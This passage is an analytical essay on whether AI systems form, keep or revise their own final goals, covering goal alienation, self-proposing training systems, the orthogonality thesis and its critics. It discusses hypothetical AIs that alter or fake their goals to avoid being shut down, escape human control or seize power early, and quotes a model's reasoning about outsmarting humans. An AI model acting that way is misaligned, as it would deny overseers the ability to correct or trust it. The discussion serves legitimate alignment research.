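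Suppose the umbrella AI worked this way. It derives the goal of keeping 5,000 umbrellas in stock from the goal of making money and the belief that empty shelves lose sales. Keeping wholesale customers happy and getting bulk discounts both raise the derived goal's desire-value further. Then customers switch to raincoats. If the AI no longer connects the stock to sales, it may keep ordering umbrellas, and may even spend the cash it needs to switch to raincoats itself. The derived goal would then work against the goal of making money. Wang calls this goal alienation.

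The psychologist Gordon Allport described something similar in people in 1937 and called it functional autonomy. Wang thinks it explains why people enjoy art, music and games "just for fun", whatever purpose these once served. Money is another example. A woman who grew up poor may save hard at thirty because she is afraid of being poor again. At seventy, she has more than she can spend but still drives across town to save a dollar on petrol. She seems to want money for itself now, though she first wanted it for safety.

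A habit can look like a goal. A man whose office has moved from the third floor to the fifth may still press the button for the third, but he won't take the stairs if the lift doesn't stop there. The saver will find another way to save if her usual petrol station closes. One could test the umbrella AI by closing its usual factory. If it gave up, it had probably been following an old routine, but if it looked for another factory, keeping 5,000 umbrellas in stock had become a goal that no longer depended on selling them.

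Wang overstates his case when he concludes that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, and that banning it would mean banning intelligence. He has a good case that a system with limited resources can't keep track of every reason for every goal, but it might keep track of the important ones. A note beside the stock target, "only while umbrellas are selling", would take almost no memory. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely in the light of new information, so a system with more memory and computing power might end up with fewer leftover goals. An AI that keeps buying umbrellas nobody wants is also failing to do the right thing by its original standard, so any goal of its own that it gains this way comes from a lapse in its competence.

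Still, every real system has limits, and a more capable one may have many more goals to keep track of. Wang's argument is about how a reasoning system has to manage its goals, while most current agents are language models, which are built quite differently. But these agents often keep notes, and a note can outlast the reason for writing it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents memory files that remained when the rest of their working context disappeared each hour. The agents rarely deleted anything from these files. One recorded as fact that it couldn't place a certain rock, and only later discovered that it could. Removing a false belief from an agent's memory improved its performance. These notes recorded beliefs, but an instruction like "keep 5,000 umbrellas in stock" could presumably outlast its purpose too.

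Wang doesn't think goal alienation will put AI out of control. A derived goal still comes from an earlier goal and a belief, so designers can influence it through both. But goal alienation does mean that choosing good original goals isn't enough, because a system's experience also affects what it ends up pursuing.

### Systems that invent their own tasks

Some researchers deliberately build systems that set themselves goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They were inspired by children, who invent problems and judge for themselves when they have solved them. In their framework, a goal is a pair

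g = (z, R)

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm at a table of blocks, z might be a spot on the table, and R might give 1 when a block is within two centimetres of the spot and 0 otherwise. The robot picks a spot, tries to get a block there, scores its own attempt and picks another. In ordinary training with many goals, engineers would choose the spots and provide the scores.

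Colas and colleagues distinguish autotelic agents from agents with a simpler kind of curiosity, which get a reward for encountering something new or surprising. An agent of the simpler kind explores without having what they call a goal. An autotelic agent gets its reward for achieving goals it has set itself, and builds up a collection of skills as it does so.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. One model plays two roles, a proposer that invents programming problems and a solver that tries to solve them. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 gives the output 7. The solver has to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the programs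 to check the answers, so nobody has to write problems or mark solutions.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts at the problem that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the solver gets it right in six. The reward is zero for problems the solver always or never gets right, because the solver would learn little from them.

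The method raised the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points, even though all the practice problems were about programming. The better model beat the previous best of its size by 1.8 points on a combined average for coding and mathematics, and its rivals had trained on problems that people had selected. But learning which problems to propose contributed little to these gains. In one comparison, the full method raised a model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for problems, the score reached 45.4.

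One model in these experiments, built on Meta's Llama, wrote in its reasoning that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said such systems still need oversight. The remark is worth following up, but a sentence in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of a goal unless the model also acts on it.

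Several systems from 2026 build on this approach. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, let the proposer explore a simulated environment, carry out a task there, and mark the subtasks along the way. The solver then earns partial credit for each subtask it completes. An agent trained like this completed 59.67% of tasks in AppWorld, a test that involves using everyday apps, compared with 62.65% for training on tasks that people had written. Most of the proposer's reward depends on difficulty, through the formula 1 − |2s − 1|, with small bonuses for including subtasks and using varied actions. The difficulty formula favours different tasks from the one in Absolute Zero:

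| Share of attempts that succeed | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Difficulty reward in Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The proposer in Absolute Zero earns the most reward for problems that the solver rarely gets right, while the one in Explorer-Zero earns the most for tasks that the solver completes half the time. Engineers wrote the reward formulas that determine which problems the models learn to propose. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) shows the same pattern in other systems. R-Zero rewards its proposer for mathematical questions that leave the solver uncertain and penalises repetition, and Agent0 adds a reward for using tools.

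In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes whole practice environments as programs, including the reward functions, and then learns to act in them. It therefore sets the standard of rightness for its own practice, but not for designing environments. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward as a designer is the difference between its scores with and without the hint. In tests on mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, the largest version scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best rival trained in a fixed set of environments.

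In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) train two models from random settings, without human material or any other natural data. One model proposes programs, and the other learns to predict what they will produce. With more computing power, the second model also gets better at predicting several kinds of natural data, and the improvement follows a regular pattern. However, the researchers still chose prediction as the skill to improve.

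A fixed criterion doesn't prove that the tasks belong to the designers, since humans also get their goals from elsewhere. But these systems invent tasks because engineers built them to, so they aren't examples of competence producing goals by itself.

Experiments that give an agent no task come closer to testing that. Cloos and colleagues put thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The agents had no task or score, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. They stacked blocks, climbed hills, bowled with a rock and tested the island's physics. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Afterwards, experienced agents generally did better than new ones on tasks such as building a tall tower, although nobody had trained them for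 those tasks.

No formula determined which activities these agents chose, but a file in each one's workspace described it as curious, easily bored and keen to learn. Five more agents ran without the file, though their model's training had presumably left it with some leanings. The goals also seem to have been short-lived. Cloos and colleagues describe the agents as holding their goals lightly, as people do in play. One agent gave up on throwing a ring after losing it in the sea, and instead built a heart in memory of the ring.

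Other experiments have the same difficulty. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the researchers told their "task-free" agents that they could do what they wanted, but also that they were designed for continuous exploration and must choose what to explore. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that an agent's design or instructions always constrain the immediate goals it comes up with, however vague the instructions are.

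A good scientist chooses which questions to ask. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds that current AI systems for scientific discovery make great progress on open problems and set their own subgoals within a task, for example by choosing which candidate solution to inspect next. It argues that they should eventually formulate the problems themselves, perhaps by proposing their own measures of success.

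## Does intelligence limit which final goals a system can have?

Many AI safety researchers think that intelligence rules out very few goals, a view usually called the orthogonality thesis. We would still be surprised to find a brilliant scientist spending her life counting the grains of sand on a beach. If intelligence ruled out pointless goals like that, a general AI set to count sand would have to stop and find something better to do, so its competence would have produced a new goal.

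### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom stated the thesis in the same 2012 paper as instrumental convergence: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so one can move along either without moving along the other. In principle, then, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". An AI far cleverer than any person could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi for ever.

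Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can agree and still count the man as intelligent, because the man could be superb at planning, and would presumably schedule painful dental work for Tuesdays.

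The orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence included judging ends well, because a system whose final goal was counting grains of sand would then not be intelligent. Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument for AI catastrophe uses a narrow meaning of intelligence in this thesis and a broader one in another premise. Olle Häggström examines their distinction in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

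Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's view that belief alone can't move anyone to act. Believing that a stove is hot doesn't make a person pull a hand away unless the person also wants to avoid being burnt. This helps answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn what is good and therefore want it. If Hume was right, learning can give the AI new beliefs, but those beliefs will move it to act only if it already has a suitable desire.

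The orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate action. An AI could have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or could be extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might also have nothing that works like a human belief or desire. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that each of these replies only describes something that might be true. That objection is fair if Bostrom is predicting how AI will turn out, but not if he is only claiming that such an AI is possible. Whether moral insight would in fact change an AI's goals is a separate question.

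Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system also has a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, and that connection may take some intelligence. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The exception for simple minds means that more intelligence makes more goals available. A thermostat can't want justice, and Jessica Taylor points out in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as a mathematician does. An AI that learned enough mathematics could come to want elegant proofs, which it couldn't have wanted before, but the exception doesn't imply that it would.

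### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in more detail, after conceding that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who want it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, because an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act intelligently. We can always make an agent less intelligent, so he only has to show that highly intelligent agents could have almost any of the remaining goals.

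Armstrong first considers agents that could exist in theory. AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises whatever reward it receives, would serve any goal that someone could turn into a reward. No real computer could ever run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources and some goal G. This agent's task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G as well as possible. If it succeeds, an intelligent agent with that goal is possible in our world, even though its designer isn't.

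Anyone who denies this has to say that for some goal G the designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it spent a million years on the problem with huge resources. Armstrong counts a whole society as a kind of agent, so they must also deny that a rich society devoted to G could achieve it. That would be hard to believe of most goals, considering how much skill ancient Egypt put into pyramids. The thought experiment doesn't prove that the designer would succeed, but it makes failure look strange.

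The second step concerns AI that is about as capable as people. If a system has a separate utility function, engineers can replace that function without changing how the system plans. Many systems, including neural networks and people, have no separate utility function, so for these Armstrong starts from the range of human motives, which covers saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". If a person could have a goal, so could an AI that copied a human brain in software. Developers could then make the goal more extreme by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour.

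Designers could also use threats. Many people would do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests putting the gunman and the victim into one program. The gunman could be a simple meter that counts paperclips and deletes the rest of the program if there are too few. The rest would need only human-level ability and a strong desire to survive.

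It isn't obvious that this AI would have paperclips as its final goal. The part that does the thinking wants to survive and would have a strong reason to tamper with the meter, much as the heating controller might warm only the corner with the thermometer. But if we count the whole program as the AI, its behaviour may still be directed at producing paperclips. Armstrong adds that a humanlike victim would probably come to share the gunman's goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

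In his third step, Armstrong considers AI much more capable than people. He thinks the thesis seems most vulnerable here, because the process that produces such an AI might not be able to reach every goal. The thesis could fail through "incompleteness", where no superintelligence designed by people could have certain large categories of goals, or through "convergence", where all such superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals.

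Armstrong thinks convergence very unlikely. A designer who wants G will usually want the AI to pursue G. If designers expected the AI's goal to change, they would try to prevent it, and convergence would happen only if they failed almost every time. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since a few kinds of goal might be impossible for an AI to have even if most were not.

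His best argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could attach it to an AI of ordinary human ability that wanted G and would act on the answers, just as a short program could turn a predictor into an umbrella seller. Anyone who denies that a superintelligent umbrella seller is possible would have to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why its answers would be useless for selling umbrellas. The combination might be less capable than the oracle alone if the AI asked poor questions, but the AI could ask the oracle which questions were worth asking.

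### Getting paid to make paperclips

Bostrom and Armstrong use the example of an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that such an AI is possible by imagining aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would not find the offer especially hard to think about. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number. They would also go on eating and do scientific research that might lead to better factories.

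Suppose an AI works through the same questions and carries out the plan with the highest number, though nobody is paying it. As Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, one can build such an AI by "hooking up that answer to motor output". *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes this line and adds that being able to build something is no reason to expect that anyone will.

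Hume also observed that people move from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Yudkowsky's AI never needs an "ought". It can answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a factory will produce or whether a different alloy would be cheaper, without believing that paperclips are good. If it turned a person into paperclips, it would never have considered the value of human life, so it wouldn't be disagreeing with us about it.

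Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, on which an agent that pursues paperclips is possible, from a strong one. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to examine itself, and that pursuing paperclips for their own sake is no harder than pursuing them for pay. Some goals would still be impossible to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no one could do for any payment.

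The strong form could be false. Perhaps an AI would keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless they were, and that blind spot also made it worse at planning. Someone the aliens paid to make paperclips wouldn't need the blind spot and could plan better. The strong form would also fail if it were much harder to ensure that an AI kept wanting paperclips than to make the paperclips.

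Yudkowsky accepts that some AI designs don't suit some goals. For example, a version of AIXI that a computer could run, given an enormous amount of time, can have goals only about what it perceives, so engineers would struggle to give it the goal of making large diamonds exist. He also reports a doubt from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who gives a significant probability to the idea that a powerful AI with limited computing resources could keep only certain goals after reflecting on them. These might be goals about the AI's own sense data, which developers can supervise more easily, and might exclude a concern for human welfare. So even if intelligence does limit final goals, we may not like the goals that remain.

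### Four claims with one name

These arguments support different claims, and people often treat support for one as support for another. It helps to separate four of them:

| Version | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Highly intelligent agents could have almost any final goal | A large class of workable goals that no such agent could have |
| No extra difficulty | Wanting something for its own sake is no harder than working out how to get it | A goal that made agents worse planners than people paid to pursue it |
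| Any environment | Almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal can last in any surroundings | Surroundings in which an intelligent agent would change its goal |
| Independence | An agent's intelligence tells us nothing about which goals it is likely to have | A tendency for more intelligent agents to have different goals |

Writers use "strong" for different versions of the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong uses it for Bostrom's original thesis, while Yudkowsky uses it for the claim about difficulty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use it for the claim about any environment. Refuting "strong orthogonality" in one sense may therefore not refute most of what other people mean by it.

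The claim about possibility has good support. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a warning from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, relies on a similar claim, that one can in principle direct intelligence towards any compact goal. Bostrom and Armstrong allow only narrow exceptions, and the oracle argument covers most goals people can describe and measure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values because the two evolved together, which raises a further question about where values come from.

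The claim about difficulty is less certain. Taylor restates it in terms of the length of a computer program:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

If this is right, engineers could write one planner and add a few lines of code for whatever goal they liked. Taylor thinks it is wrong, because real agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. An agent's goals depend on its concepts, and its concepts change as it learns. A child who wants to go to heaven and later stops believing in it can't simply keep the same goal.

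Even if Taylor's formula were right, some goals would be more likely than others. Suppose a dull planner takes 20 bits of code and a clever one takes 30, while the goal of making paperclips takes 10 and promoting human welfare takes 15. Real programs would be far longer. If each extra bit halves the chance of getting a program, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments, the paperclip goal is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the human welfare goal. This ratio is the same for both planners, so knowing which planner an agent has doesn't change how likely each goal is.

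But suppose the clever planner has a good concept of human welfare because it needs one to predict what people will do. Describing the welfare goal might take 11 bits for the clever planner and still take 15 for the dull one. Paperclips would then be twice as likely as welfare among clever agents, but still 32 times as likely among dull ones. Knowing an agent's intelligence would help us predict its goals, even though every pairing of intelligence and goal remained possible.

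Real developers don't pick programs at random, which is another reason to doubt that intelligence and final goals are independent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the orthogonality thesis as roughly the claim that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between the two. They could still be correlated for other reasons. Red paint sticks to cars as well as it sticks to fire engines, but a red vehicle is still much more likely than a blue one to be a fire engine. If only a few companies could afford to build the most capable AI, a system's capability would be evidence about who trained it, and so about the goals they meant it to have.

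*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the concern that people move, without noticing, from the claim that intelligence and goals can be combined in any way to the claim that they are independent. In a small poll about what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. Neither poll is strong evidence, since some people may have taken "no relationship" to mean no logical connection. Still, Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" sounds like a statement about likelihood, though his arguments are mostly about what could exist.

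The essay lists several reasons why capable AI might tend to have goals that suit people. Almost all developers want such goals, and giving them to an AI may be no harder than giving it others. Modelling human social life may also be difficult without some real sense of social responsibility. By contrast, Bostrom expects simple goals, such as calculating pi, to be easier to build than humanlike ones. Each of these predictions needs evidence about how people build AI, which an argument about possible minds can't provide.

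### When it pays to change a goal

An agent usually has a good reason to keep its final goal. If an AI that wants paperclips considers switching its goal to thumbtacks, it will judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and normally there would be fewer. Miller and colleagues look for situations in which switching would result in more paperclips.

They imagine a paperclip AI that realises its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe from being turned off. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving to make a billion paperclips with its old goal, and a 90% chance of surviving to make half a billion with the new one. Changing its goal raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 million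 to 450 million, so the old goal itself favours the change.

Miller and colleagues say three conditions would account for most cases like this. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. In their story, a secret change would not help the AI, because the programmers would still turn it off.

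A change of goal can also help in bargaining. Suppose two agents will get $100 if they can agree how to split it, and nothing if they can't. If one had changed its goals so that it visibly couldn't bear to take less than $80, it would probably get $80, since the other would rather have $20 than nothing. But if both had changed their goals in this way, neither would get anything. An AI that had visibly come to hate giving in to blackmail would also be a poor target for blackmailers.

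These changes wouldn't always make an AI nicer. For example, an AI might be defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong (worth 0 to the AI), destroy it if they know it is weak (−100), and only raid the fields if they can't tell (−10). If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Its average result is then −50. If everyone knows it can lie, nobody believes it, and it gets −10 every time.

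A more intelligent AI would understand these situations better, so the goal it ended up with would depend partly on its intelligence. How much it would change its goal also depends on its surroundings. An AI much more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need anyone's trust and could keep its goal, while one with a few powerful neighbours would probably adjust it.

Miller and colleagues think an AI might give up almost all of its original goal in a struggle where falling slightly behind meant destruction. Let p be the share of its utility function devoted to influencing other agents, for instance by valuing loyalty to allies, and 1 − p the share for everything else, such as paperclips. If a higher p brings in more resources, an AI at 0.6 will outcompete its neighbours at 0.5. Once they catch up, it has to go to 0.7 to get ahead again, and p moves towards 1. The AIs might all end up with nearly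 the same utility function, unless they agreed to limit p or a mixture of aggressive and passive agents proved stable.

This is a good reason to reject the claim that any pairing of intelligence and final goal can last in any environment, though perhaps few people held it. Bostrom's 2012 paper already mentions an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will deal with it. Miller and colleagues accept that their examples don't refute the claim that any pairing is possible, since the paperclip AI would keep its goal in some environments.

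Their examples bear more directly on whether an AI will form its own goals. The AI in the story gains a final goal that nobody specified by examining the goal it had, and by that standard the new goal is its own. But it needed the old goal to choose the new one, so the story doesn't show how a system without goals would get any. An AI will also often have easier ways to win trust than changing its final goal. The umbrella AI could pay its factory in advance, and then the factory wouldn't need to understand the AI's utility function. If an AI could fake the change or arrange to reverse it later, it would have reason to do that instead.

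### Would pointless goals lose?

Competition also matters in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which a user named lumpenspace posted in April 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Lumpenspace accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but rejects the prediction that an AI would keep a pointless goal through realistic training, competition and self-improvement. "Strong" orthogonality here means that prediction, which is yet another use of the word "strong".

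According to lumpenspace, an AI's goal isn't separate from the rest of its thinking. "Paperclip" is an everyday concept for a piece of bent wire. If an AI with the goal of making paperclips came to understand matter in ways we can't imagine, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, and would have to resist changes that made it more adaptable. Rivals that wanted greater intelligence and more options for their own sake wouldn't have to spend resources on either task, so they would win a long enough contest. The post draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that under selection the means of survival become ends, and that intelligence is the chief one.

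Lumpenspace offers human beings as weak evidence that goals can broaden. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants now map the faint radiation left from the early universe. Lumpenspace asks why, if people's goals have broadened this much, we should expect a far more intelligent AI to keep a narrow goal.

The size of the burden matters a great deal. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while its rival uses some of its resources to make paperclips each year and grows by 9%. After a century, the first will be about two and a half times as large. But a patient paperclip AI could also reinvest everything for a century and make its paperclips afterwards. Its only disadvantage would then be the resources it needed to keep track of what a paperclip was. lumpenspace replies that selection also depends on whether a system's motives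 hold up as it changes. This is reasonable, but the post doesn't estimate how often paperclip motives would fail to hold up. An AI that wanted intelligence for its own sake would also have to keep track of what counted as intelligence, which doesn't seem any easier.

The burden of keeping track of what counts as a paperclip also doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about difficulty. People working for the aliens would have the same burden, since they wouldn't get paid if they lost track. The burden comes from the goal itself, and wanting paperclips for their own sake doesn't add to it.

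Someone replying to the post points out that ants are very successful without being very clever. Large numbers of simple AIs that copied themselves quickly and adopted one another's useful tricks might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Thinking takes energy, so selection can favour doing less of it. lumpenspace answers that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This may be true of ants, but it doesn't show that fast-copying AIs would be as harmless.

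The strongest objection, as lumpenspace accepts, is that an AI with a pointless goal might need to win only once, by gaining so much power early on that no rival ever arose. Lumpenspace replies that the AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict, all of which takes intelligence. But an AI could value intelligence as a means to these things and still use all its remaining resources to make paperclips.

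The post gives two examples of results that would count against its view. One is increasingly capable models keeping the exact targets of their training while their concepts change. The other is agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence, in complex environments. Researchers could test both, at least on a small scale, but the post reports no such tests. Even if its prediction is right, the new goals would come from rivalry between many systems, so it gives no reason to think that one AI looking after one house would come to want intelligence for its own sake.

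### Having a goal and forming one

Armstrong assumes that an intelligent system will have a final goal. This assumption is not part of any of the four claims. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ended up making ice cream in any circumstances would have ice cream among its goals. He then asks which goals such an agent could have. The thesis is compatible with a system like Scientist AI, which only answers questions, and with one that invents a new final goal every day.

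The research assistant that had learned to love clear results would get better at pursuing them as it became more intelligent. So the separation of intelligence and goals doesn't imply that a cleverer AI will just be better at doing what we ask, though people who expect AI to stay obedient sometimes argue that it does. The thesis also allows kind goals as readily as terrible ones, so it doesn't show that a very intelligent AI will probably have terrible goals, as others believe it does. Yudkowsky uses it to support two more modest points: people could build a nice AI, and if they try and fail, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice.

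The thesis is a problem for the view that generality must lead to new final goals. Suppose the only final goal of the AI in the cold house were to protect its owner's bank balance. When the boiler failed, it could compare the plumber's fee with the price of a new kitchen, drain the pipes and leave the house freezing until the owner got home. It would have handled a situation nobody foresaw without adding anything to its final goal. If such an AI is possible, general competence doesn't require a system to replace the final goal it was given. Whether the AIs people actually build will keep theirs depends on how they reflect, compete and learn.

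## Would a general intelligence question and revise the goals it was given?

Arguments that a general AI would revise its goals often show only that it could evaluate them. Evaluating a goal, acting on the evaluation, and ending up with a goal that nobody else supplied are separate steps, and each can happen without the next. A lawyer who has wanted to become a partner since she was twenty-five takes all three if, at forty, she asks herself why she wants it, finds no good answer, and leaves to open a bakery. Many lawyers ask themselves the same question and stay, and some leave for a job that someone else chose. Likewise, an AI with the final goal of counting sand might conclude that counting sand is pointless and go on counting, or stop and do whatever its owner suggests.

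### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, start from a common argument that AI might wipe out humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in nearly every kind of thinking, is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If both premises are true, a superintelligence could have a goal that required our extinction, and nobody could stop it.

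Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal a system has. The claim about losing control depends on general intelligence, which in people includes thinking about which goals to have. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

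Müller and Cannon think an AI would need general intelligence to escape control, and they use AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an example. It plays at a superhuman level but endangers nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that tries to secure computing power and electricity so that it can play better chess. To come up with that plan, the computer would have to see the game as one part of a larger world. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames. An adult playing chess with a small child does it too, and may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war.

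In the usual story, a vastly improved AlphaGo could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary and ask why an AI that could think that far beyond the game would stop there. Someone could defend the limit by saying that the AI couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't do so, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revised ones. But people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so each of these answers needs an argument.

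Häggström, a mathematician, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but argues that being able to consider a statement doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. For example, a more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts includes the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility", everything else being equal. For an AI that cares only about Go, utility means games won, so the claim is false, and intelligence helps the AI avoid believing it. If "negative utility" instead means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the AI can agree and keep pursuing its goal, because it doesn't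 care about either.

Häggström has the stronger argument on the main point. An AI that seized a power station to win at Go would have to consider a very wide range of means, but it wouldn't need any view about whether Go is worth winning. Even the general in Müller and Cannon's comparison gives up a battle to win the war and never asks whether to change sides. Müller and Cannon make a good case that an AI able to escape control could evaluate its final goal, but they don't show that doing so would change its behavior.

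Another part of Häggström's reply is less convincing. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip AI couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that the final goal of an AI that switched had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. By this reasoning, no such switch could count as revising a final goal, so we can predict very little from the claim that AIs won't revise their final goals. People who told an AI to make paperclips would be just as surprised to find it preserving ecosystems, whether or not we call the switch a revision of its final goal. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

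*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using "intelligence" to mean optimising for a goal taken as given, and "wisdom" to mean questioning whether the goal is worth the effort. This is clearer, but it doesn't settle whether a very intelligent AI would also be wise.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

The standard argument against revision is that an AI would judge a change to its final goal by that same goal, and by that standard the change looks bad. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would reject caring about ecosystems instead, just as it would reject making thumbtacks, because it would still judge its options by how many paperclips they produce. Bostrom calls this protection of final goals "goal-content integrity" and counts it among the subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal.

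The exceptions are cases where a change serves the old goal, like the paperclip AI that adopted its programmers' wishes to avoid being turned off. Häggström imagines a paperclip AI threatened by a stronger one whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. If the paperclip AI refuses to adopt that goal, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip AI works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It has evaluated and revised its goal, but it judged the change by the old goal, and the new one came from the stronger AI.

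People seem to change their final goals without any such threat. Defenders of the standard case reply that most people never had a clear final goal, because evolution and upbringing left them with a jumble of wishes. Häggström regards human flexibility as a symptom of confusion about what we want. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent to the AI's steadiness is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), proposes that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers can fit this proposal, since they refuse food but still feel hungry. They can override the drive because they also care about something else. An AI with only one final goal would have no other goal that could override it.

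*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* objects that once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. This is plausible as a point about rationality. If a woman planning a trip to Rome loses interest, it isn't irrational for her to cancel her flight. But if she still wants to go, and knows that a certain film would put her off, she has a reason not to watch it. An AI that chose its actions by their expected effect on the number of paperclips would likewise avoid a change of goal that it foresaw, whether or not rationality required it to.

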